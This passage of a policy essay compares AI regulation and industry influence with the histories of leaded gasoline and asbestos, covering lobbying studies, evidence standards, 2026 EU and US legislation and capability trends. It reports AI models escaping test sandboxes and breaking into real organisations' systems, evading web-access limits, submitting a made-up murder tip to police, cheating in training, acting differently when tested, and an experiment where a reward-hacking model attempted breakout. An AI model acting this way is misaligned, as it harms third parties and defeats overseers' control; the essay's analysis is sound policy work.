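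The evidence about staff is thinner and comes mainly from leaks. In internal documents, Google told scientists to "strike a positive tone" and, on certain subjects, to consult the policy and public relations teams before publishing. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the terms and apologised. Bengio and colleagues list whistleblower protections among the measures that China, the European Union and the United States have begun to introduce.

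American law gives companies a reason to keep quiet even internally. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes standard legal advice that engineers should be careful about describing a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer may read them to a jury. The asbestos companies learned this from the Simpson and Brown letters. Casper and colleagues also point out that Microsoft never published an account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, although other developers could have learned from one.

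### Studies of lobbying

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI’s Regulatory Capture*, looked for signs of it in 100 news stories. They listed 27 patterns, from lobbying and political donations to exaggerating what AI can do, and found 249 instances. The most common justifications for the companies' conduct were that regulation stifles innovation and that it is red tape.

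The stories came from two sources. Researchers had collected the first 25 because they concerned regulation and corporate influence. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. The two samples gave very different results:

| | Researchers' own collection | Reuters |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 25 | 75 |
| Instances per story | 3.2 | 2.3 |
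| Stories that mention lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Stories about officials moving to companies or the reverse | 24% | 5% |
| Stories with the "red tape" argument | 28% | 11% |

Lobbying was therefore 13 times as common in the hand-picked stories as in the ordinary news reports, so nobody can use the total of 249 to estimate how much capture there is. Lobbying isn't necessarily rare, though, because lobbyists do much of their work in private and Reuters can report only what it finds out.

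The stories were also difficult to code. Two researchers read each of the 100 stories separately. They chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 and had no pattern in common for 35. They settled the disagreements by discussion, which is reasonable, but another pair might have settled them differently. Some patterns also stretch the meaning of capture. For example, a company that breaks copyright law has done something wrong without gaining any control over a regulator.

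Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of this changed a law. Their study is most useful as a catalogue, like the Science for Profit Model. It appeared at a conference that, by its own account, technology companies help sponsor, so their money evidently does not stop the conference from publishing harsh criticism.

Birhane and colleagues draw on an earlier study with a different method, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), by Kevin Wei and three colleagues. Wei's team interviewed 17 AI policy experts, 15 of whom named agenda-setting as a way companies gain influence. Ten mentioned influence over academics. The experts worried mostly that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Interviews can reveal private influence that never reaches the news, but they record what experts believe, and well-known histories of the tobacco industry may have shaped those beliefs.

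The risk of regulatory capture can also count against regulation. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that capture is most likely where technology changes fast, a few firms hold most of the resources and officials know less than the industry, all of which is true of AI. A new regulator might therefore end up serving the largest companies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would also try to capture a regulator, because AI threatens their income. These are good reasons to design a regulator carefully but weaker reasons to have none, since the companies would then make the same decisions with no outside check.

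### How much evidence should come first

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. He wrote that regulation must rest on empirical evidence. Several members of Congress had opposed the bill because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Around the same time, 17 researchers published *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which argued that governments should require a high standard of evidence for the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

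Casper and colleagues reply that such a standard can make the evidence harder to get. They give several reasons why the existing evidence is likely to understate the risks:

- Companies choose what to disclose.
- Researchers study what they can easily measure. A test can catch a model that insults an ethnic group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is much harder to detect.
- A good record says little about rare disasters. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded.

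Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what a company may do with its product, from process regulation, which governs how the company goes about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to list ingredients on the label is a process rule. They concede that a lack of evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process rules, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had adopted nine in full and five in part. The United States and Britain had each adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

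This distinction would have helped in 1926. The clearance of leaded gasoline depended on further research, but no rule required anyone to do that research, and sales continued under the Kehoe paradigm.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they treat the demand for evidence as a sign of bad faith. They invite readers to guess which of three quotations came from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels and which from the letter against SB 1047. The quotations sound alike, but people who are right also ask for evidence, as the lead companies did over EPA's 1972 equation. Casper and colleagues report that five of the 17 researchers, including a vice president of Meta, had ties to AI businesses that the article did not disclose. The article later carried a note that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming them. Readers should have been told about the ties, but the ties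 do not make the argument wrong.

They also understate the harm a badly aimed process rule could do, which they think is some unnecessary paperwork at worst. A written risk assessment can end up in court, so a rule that required companies to report what they found, without requiring them to look for anything, would reward those that looked least. The list avoids this problem by requiring tests as well as reports.

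Bengio and colleagues call the general problem an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. As an example of a rule that quickly became outdated, they cite laws that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when the models answer questions, so a company could build a more capable model without crossing the threshold.

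Their report takes no side on policy. Its writers and advisers include Stephen Casper, first author of the *Pitfalls* paper, and several people the paper criticises, which suggests that the two camps disagree less than their slogans imply. The 17 researchers objected to "highly committal" policy but also called for incident reporting and monitoring. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether governments should make these measures compulsory now.

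AI companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, also reviewed drafts of the international report. They could comment, but the writers kept full control of the text, so the companies had no veto like the one Ethyl obtained over the Bureau of Mines.

### The law in December 2026

The European Union has the strongest law in force. Its AI Act became law in 2024, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of yearly turnover. The first test of the law, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), concerns AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that hacked other companies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that by early December the Commission was assessing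 the companies' answers and could open formal investigations within weeks. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption may cover what happened, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

The Act still leaves much to the companies. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that it relies more heavily on industry self-regulation than earlier European product laws did, and that its provisions on general-purpose models are vague because legislators added them late. A code of practice, which companies helped draft, fills in the details. Birhane and colleagues cite critics who say each draft was weaker than the last, until protections for human rights became optional. Meta still refused to sign the final version.

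The EU reached enforceable AI rules less than four years after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, while American limits on leaded gasoline took 54 years. Scientists were warning about advanced AI long before ChatGPT, so counting from its release understates the EU's delay, but the delay is much shorter whichever starting date is used.

American policy has changed direction more than once. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, and the federal government later began fighting the states' attempts to regulate them, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the latest shift to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The White House had spent the previous months dismissing concerns about AI and national security.

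In June, two members of the House of Representatives, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft of the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that it would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it. On 23 July, seven weeks after the draft, the two introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, a pace that *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act* considers fast for Congress on any subject. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that by mid-September, committees had passed 11 AI bills but the full House had voted on none of them.

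*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious proposals that were before Congress by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. In October, Politico published a fourth text, a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

| Proposal | Who would test models | When the government could block a model | Other main points |
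|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | If it found the model dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Before release, since every advanced model would need approval | Works as a licensing system |
| SAFE AI Act, a draft | Government evaluators inside the companies | Before release or internal use | Binding standards, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |
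| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators, who would need no licence | After showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Overrides some state laws |

Hashim and colleagues think the SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three bills, and it is the only one with a Republican sponsor. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although the government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once.

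Without waiting for Congress, the White House has told frontier developers, through a body called the SI Force, to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. The auditors will not be company employees, but the companies will choose and pay them. Kehoe's laboratory had the same weakness, even though it was formally part of a university. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on the developer for their next contract.

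### Companies that warn about their own products

The lead and asbestos companies told the public that their products were safe, and the sponsors of the Saranac experiments had the paragraph on tumours removed. AI companies, by contrast, often publish evidence that their products are dangerous. In 2025 several released new models with extra safeguards after failing to rule out, in their own tests, that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Anthropic has described how criminals used its model Claude for fraud and malware. OpenAI and Anthropic themselves disclosed the hacking that the European Commission is looking into.

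This is the best evidence against a simple comparison with lead and asbestos. A published bad result shows that a company does not hide everything, but only the company knows how many others it has withheld. By the end of 2025, 12 companies had published or updated documents on how they would manage severe risks. Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on how well these plans work, and no established way for outsiders to check a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable.

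Governments also do some of the testing, using publicly paid staff at Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI. But the institutes face a technical problem that no one had with lead, because some models now distinguish tests from real use and behave differently.

Political spending has not always got the companies what they wanted. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, backed a campaign group that pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies friendly to the industry. Transformer, the newsletter that Hashim edits, wrote after the November 2026 elections that the industry's groups had done poorly and those favouring AI safety had done well. It also wrote that AI as an issue had decided few races, so the result is better evidence of the limits of campaign money than of what voters want.

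Within weeks Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Critics have long suspected that such appeals serve the companies. Some argue that calling a product a danger to humanity implies that it is very powerful, which attracts investors. That is plausible, but it would be an odd strategy for a company that wanted to avoid regulation, since the Mythos announcement helped turn a hostile White House towards oversight.

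Another version is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harm happening now. Strauss and colleagues find some support for this, since research on bias gets far more attention in universities than in companies. A company could also use safety work to keep control of the rules. Yew and Judge argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) that developers' own evaluations steer regulators towards voluntary standards written by the industry. The warnings could serve these purposes and still be true and sincere, as W. C. Hueper's tobacco-funded findings on asbestos were.

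The critics have a stronger case when they suggest that companies ask for rules in order to get mild ones. Anthropic's leaked bill is better evidence of what the company wants than its public warnings, because the company wrote the bill for legislators and did not expect the public to read it. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill then before Congress. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The bill would let a government block a model only if it convinced a court that a catastrophe was imminent, a standard the EPA could not have met for leaded gasoline in 1973.

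## Which mechanisms would work for fast-acting AI harms

The harms people fear from AI vary much more in speed than those of lead and asbestos, so a tactic that would hide one of them might be useless for another. Three kinds are worth separating:

- Slow and diffuse harm builds up in many people at once. Users may grow emotionally dependent on a chatbot, for example, or lose skills because they leave the work to an AI.
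- Repeated acute incidents are separate events with identifiable victims, such as an AI agent breaking into a company's computers.
- A sudden irreversible catastrophe would happen once and leave nobody able to undo it. A common example is a takeover by a misaligned system, meaning an AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend and that people can no longer stop.

Nobody has seen a takeover, and researchers disagree widely about how likely one is. The boundaries also blur, since a single intrusion could in principle grow into a catastrophe. But the mechanisms that kept lead and asbestos on sale would work quite differently for the three:

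| Mechanism | Slow, diffuse harm | Repeated incidents | One catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical doubt | Strong: each person changes little, and loneliness has many causes | Weak: logs show what the agent did | None: before the event there are no figures to dispute, and afterwards nobody would doubt it |
| Shifting costs to other people later | Strong: families and schools pay years afterwards | Weak: victims can sue while the same managers are in charge | Weak: managers would suffer too, though no company could pay for all the damage |
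| Agenda control | Strong: companies hold the users' conversations | Strong: companies hold most of the logs | Strong: companies test their most capable models in private |
| Claims that no alternative exists | Fairly strong: many users like the product as it is | Strong: companies can say that defenders need the same tools as attackers | Strong: each company can say that rivals would go on without it |
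| Lobbying for delay | Strong: no single event forces a decision | Strong between incidents, weaker just after one | Strong beforehand, and there may be no afterwards |
| Demanding proof of harm | Strong: proof takes years of study | Weak for the incident itself, stronger against wider rules | Very strong until the event, when proof comes too late |

### Doubt and delayed costs

Emotional dependence on chatbots would probably be as easy to dispute as the effect of lead on children. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night may become lonelier, but might have done so without it.

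Technology companies already use this defence for older products. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, reports that experts for Meta and YouTube argued in a lawsuit in March 2026 that the evidence was too weak to blame their products for addiction. He also shares the suspicion that AI companies talk about catastrophe to distract people from present harms, and adds that such talk makes them look like the only ones who can control what they have built.

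Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing. Official documents on AI risk from before 2023 did not mention the collapse of society. In September 2023 the president of the European Commission repeated the companies' warning, and a few months later she pushed to weaken the AI Act. The timing is suggestive but doesn't show that the warnings caused the change. In April 2026 Kayser-Bril also wrote that the warnings owed more to films than to facts. That claim became harder to defend that summer, when two companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers.

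Casting doubt on the cause of harm helps a company much less after a computer intrusion. Britain's AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 with its usual safeguards off and internet access on. In nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the limits of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Nobody needed a comparison group to link those actions to the model. A company can still argue about how much such an incident matters, but it can't attribute the harm to another source, as leaded gasoline makers could by pointing to old paint.

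Delay also helps companies shift the cost of harm onto others, but the victim of an intrusion may be able to identify the developer within months. A catastrophe would harm the company's own managers too. Other people would still bear some of the cost, because a company can't pay out more than it owns. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, other people would bear at least 90% of it, so a purely selfish company that expected to survive the disaster would spend too little on preventing it.

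### Control over evidence

Agenda control doesn't require slow harm. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a recent example. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to remove any information that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the information could help other developers.

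These terms were much better than the veto that the Bureau of Mines gave the Ethyl Corporation. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had removed evidence and which findings depended on it. Anthropic's reason is believable, since its rivals would like to know how it works. But outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, and they would be in the same position if a company had removed the evidence to hide a danger.

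Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. If so, governments have less time to prepare than they thought, and the best evidence on how much less is confidential. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calls Anthropic's redactions irresponsible and notes that OpenAI has published far more detailed data about its own use of AI.

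### Claims that nobody can stop alone

In 1925 Thomas Midgley said that tetraethyl lead was the only material that could stop engine knock, although his own laboratory had found others. AI companies instead claim that none of them can safely slow down alone, even though developers increasingly agree that progress may soon have to slow, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

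AI developers are more honest in making their claim than Midgley was in making his. If one developer stopped for a year, many of its customers would move to a rival, and the danger might hardly fall. Developers also use the claim to ask for a common rule, whereas the lead companies wanted officials to leave them alone. Still, the claim gives developers a reason to carry on until a common rule exists, and nobody knows when that will be.

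The companies' actions so far suggest that the claim is true of long halts but not of short ones. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several times when the company slowed part of its work without waiting for its competitors. In February it threw away three days of training after a model learned to cheat. In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated tasks on which models practise, for about a month. After the intrusions came to light in July, it paused the riskiest training for several weeks.

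OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in the same kind of training, though neither company is stopping, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). The article also presents Anthropic's transfer of about 150 engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of its response to the incidents. But Anthropic says this effort began in April and most teams had finished by early summer, before anyone at the company knew about the intrusions.

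Lobbying can stall a bill in committee whether the harm it addresses takes forty years or a few hours to appear.

### Proof before a first catastrophe

A promise like Robert Kehoe's, to stop sales once somebody proves a danger, is useful only if stopping still helps by then. Stopping would have helped with lead because lead did its damage gradually, but it would not help with an AI takeover, because a strict sceptic would not accept any proof short of the takeover itself.

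Until a fast-acting AI harm occurs, a company could truthfully say that nobody has shown one. Demanding proof may therefore be a stronger defense than it was for lead. Critics of leaded gasoline could at least look for poisoned people, and eventually they measured lead in children's teeth, but a harm that has not happened has no victims to study.

A clean record is also weak evidence of safety. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI carries no risk of catastrophe and a 50% chance that it carries a 5% risk each year. After three years without a catastrophe, the chance that the 5% risk is real falls only to 46%, because even with that risk there is an 86% chance of three years without one. The record is even weaker evidence if the models become more capable each year, since the risk was then smaller in earlier years.

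Hiscott (2025) concludes in *Smokescreen* that governments should not wait for clear proof of harm. She quotes S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, who called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay". Green knew the tactic from inside the industry, but his claim that this was "always" so goes too far, because a government that needed no evidence could ban anything that somebody had imagined going wrong.

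Governments need evidence from before a disaster, such as experiments and near misses. In one such experiment in 2026, Anthropic researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments in which it could score well by cheating. They then put it into simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tried to break out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. It was also willing to give advice on making biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, behaved much better in the hacking simulations.

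Like Leroy Gardner's mouse experiments, this one is useful as a controlled warning of what could happen outside the laboratory. Anthropic published its result, unlike the sponsors of Gardner's work at Saranac. But someone who wants to delay regulation can correctly reply that the attacks were simulated and the training was deliberately bad. An official who had to prove actual harm could not act on the experiment, but would have a much better chance if showing a significant risk were enough, as it was for EPA in the 1976 lead case.

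### Eighteen months and five doublings

The delays over lead and asbestos lasted decades, but with AI even a wait of a year or two may be harmful because the product changes much faster. AI models improve within months, whereas the lead additive of 1970 was the same compound as in 1925.

METR measures this with the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the SAFE AI Act, one of the bills before Congress, would take effect 18 months after it became law. At that rate the wait would span five doublings:

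$$2^{18/3.6} = 2^5 = 32$$

The best public models in November 2026 had a time horizon of up to 27 hours. Even if legislators wrote the bill with today's models in mind, most of it would first apply to models that could finish tasks 32 times as long. Those tasks would take up to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. The government would still have the bill's emergency orders in the meantime.

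EPA's 1973 limits took three years to come into force, a short delay in the history of lead. At this rate, AI time horizons would double ten times in three years, growing about a thousandfold. Honest researchers would also struggle to keep up. By the end of a careful one-year study of a new model, the latest models would have about ten times its time horizon.

The calculation measures capability and not harm. A model that can finish a task 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous, and safety methods may improve over the same 18 months. It also assumes that the trend continues. A slower trend gives a much smaller figure:

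| Doubling time | Doublings in 18 months | Increase in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate | 5 | 32-fold |
| 4 months, the rate Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier chart | 4.5 | 23-fold |
| 6 months, slightly faster than the average for 2019–2025 | 3 | 8-fold |

The estimates for individual models are also rough. In January, Cotra predicted that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By early March, METR had estimated a new model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 66, and she decided her forecast had been much too low. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but METR had added harder tasks by then, so the numbers are not strictly comparable.

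Naam makes a more basic criticism, that METR's tasks are too tidy. He compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data OpenAI and Google had published on their own staff's use of AI, both at an 80% success rate. For the same models, the extrapolated figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. A constant gap wouldn't change the doubling time, so the gap alone doesn't affect the calculation. But he also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which does affect it.

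METR's own results suggest the same for work that is hard to check. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not find one of the designs useful. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had expected, which could speed up the trend, but that a shortage of computing power could still slow it down. A 32-fold increase is therefore a reasonable estimate for software tasks with checkable answers, but probably too high for messier work. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the models of mid-2028 would be very different from the ones legislators are discussing now.

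### The incidents of 2026

Events in the summer and autumn of 2026 tested how companies and governments respond to fast-acting AI harm. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through an unknown software flaw. They had then reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data.

The disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes how its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during hacking tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup error had left the test environment connected. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth case, a January intrusion that the first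 search, of about 141,000 records, had missed. Staff found it in August while gathering records for METR to review. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) covers milder cases. Claude had exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, bypassed barriers to restricted data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact", but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

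One case shows how a fast event can stay hidden. Late on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a made-up eyewitness account through a Philadelphia police page about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out tasks on random web pages. The police site marked the tip as spam, so no detective saw it.

The police criticised Anthropic for taking two months to report its model's false tip, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The full delay was 81 days, but most of it was not a decision to stay silent, because nobody noticed the tip for the first 72. Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police nine days later, on 7 October, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false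 tip* (2026).

A fast-acting harm is therefore easy to trace only if somebody is looking. The police took the false tip for spam, and only Anthropic's logs could show that an AI had written it. Anthropic deserves credit for searching and publishing what it found. But the January intrusion stayed hidden for about seven months, nearly two doublings at METR's rate, and was discovered while the company was preparing for an outside review. This is a good argument for giving outsiders regular access to the logs.

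The European Commission asked both companies, among other things, whether the breaches had affected organisations in the EU. Stanciuc reports that its decision on formal investigations could slip to January. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the intrusions could count as a failure to assess risks, despite the AI Act's exemption for research. Even if the Commission acts in December, it will do so more than four months after OpenAI's disclosure.

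### Comparison with Bayway

Officials moved much faster in 1924. Kovarik recounts that when the first worker from the Bayway plant died, the county medical examiner called the district attorney, whose investigation alerted the newspapers. New Jersey's labour officials shut the plant in early November. Soon after the deaths, Time described health authorities as "thoroughly frightened" and reported that some sellers had voluntarily stopped selling leaded gasoline until someone could show it was harmless. Production later stopped for more than nine months, according to Rosner and Markowitz.

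Five men died within a week at Bayway, while the incidents of 2026 involved computers and websites. The deaths also became public through a doctor who did not work for the company, whereas in 2026 the companies themselves disclosed the hacking of Hugging Face, the break-ins that Anthropic's searches found, and the false police tip.

But the rules that quickly followed Bayway protected workers and did nothing about exhaust. Once factory workers stopped going insane, leaded gasoline looked safe, and it stayed on sale for another sixty years.

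Much of Anthropic's response also concerned the test environments where the accident happened. It built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test, moved its riskiest tests to stronger isolation, and asked outside testers to check that their environments were sealed. These measures are sensible, but they don't change what a model will do if it escapes. Anthropic acknowledges this and names two deeper problems. The models may have explained away signs that their targets were real, and they were willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.

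The company has also done more about these problems than the lead companies did about exhaust. During the April freeze, it flagged more than 10% of its training environments for faults such as rewarding cheating. It also admits that staff sometimes wrongly dismissed its monitors' warnings and left faulty environments in use. A regulator could still repeat the mistake of 1926, because it is much easier for an inspector to check whether a test environment is sealed than whether a model is reckless.

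AI regulators may be able to learn more from small incidents than investigators could from Bayway. Concentrated vapour poisoned the workers there, and it injured people differently from the street dust that children were exposed to, so studying the workers revealed little about the children. The intrusions and a possible takeover may have a common cause, since a model that will harm strangers to pass a test could do worse with more power. If so, investigators who find out why the intrusions happened will also learn something about what could cause a takeover.

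### Objections to the comparison

Makers of lead and asbestos could profit while other people fell ill, but a catastrophe would also harm AI developers, which is a good reason to doubt that their executives would knowingly hide a certain disaster. Many people at these companies also seem worried. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). It asks the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary, but does not ask it to slow development now.

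A company may keep taking a risk even when its own people share the danger. Suppose five similar companies each add one percentage point to the yearly risk of a catastrophe. A company that stops alone gives up its whole business and lowers the risk from 5% to 4%, or by less if its customers move to the other four. Each company could therefore want all five to stop and still carry on. The developer that thinks the risk is smallest will also be the last to stop, and it may be the one that has misjudged the risk. The executives who sold leaded gasoline also shared its risks, since their own children breathed the exhaust, and Midgley kept promoting the additive after it had poisoned him.

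Another objection is that visible incidents may prompt broad rules, so that AI avoids the decades of inaction seen with lead. In September 2026, the main sponsors of three state laws on frontier AI called the summer's events a "warning shot" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026). They already supported regulation, so their statement is weak evidence that the incidents changed anyone's mind.

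History gives the objection better support. The deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide led to a law that covered every new drug, while the deaths at Bayway led only to handling rules. One likely reason is that Congress already had a reform bill in 1937 but nothing similar in 1925. With several AI bills before Congress, December 2026 looks more like 1937 than 1925. But a long run of minor incidents could make a new law less likely if people get used to them.

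The most general objection is that two famous examples of long delay cannot show how likely a long delay is for AI, so any prediction about AI regulation based on them is a guess. Both products also had fixed properties, while a developer can retrain a model, restrict it or withdraw it from its own servers within days.

The histories are more useful as a list of things to check, because the answers don't depend on the analogy. For example, Anthropic's right to remove evidence from METR's assessment would matter even if Ethyl had never had a veto over the Bureau of Mines.
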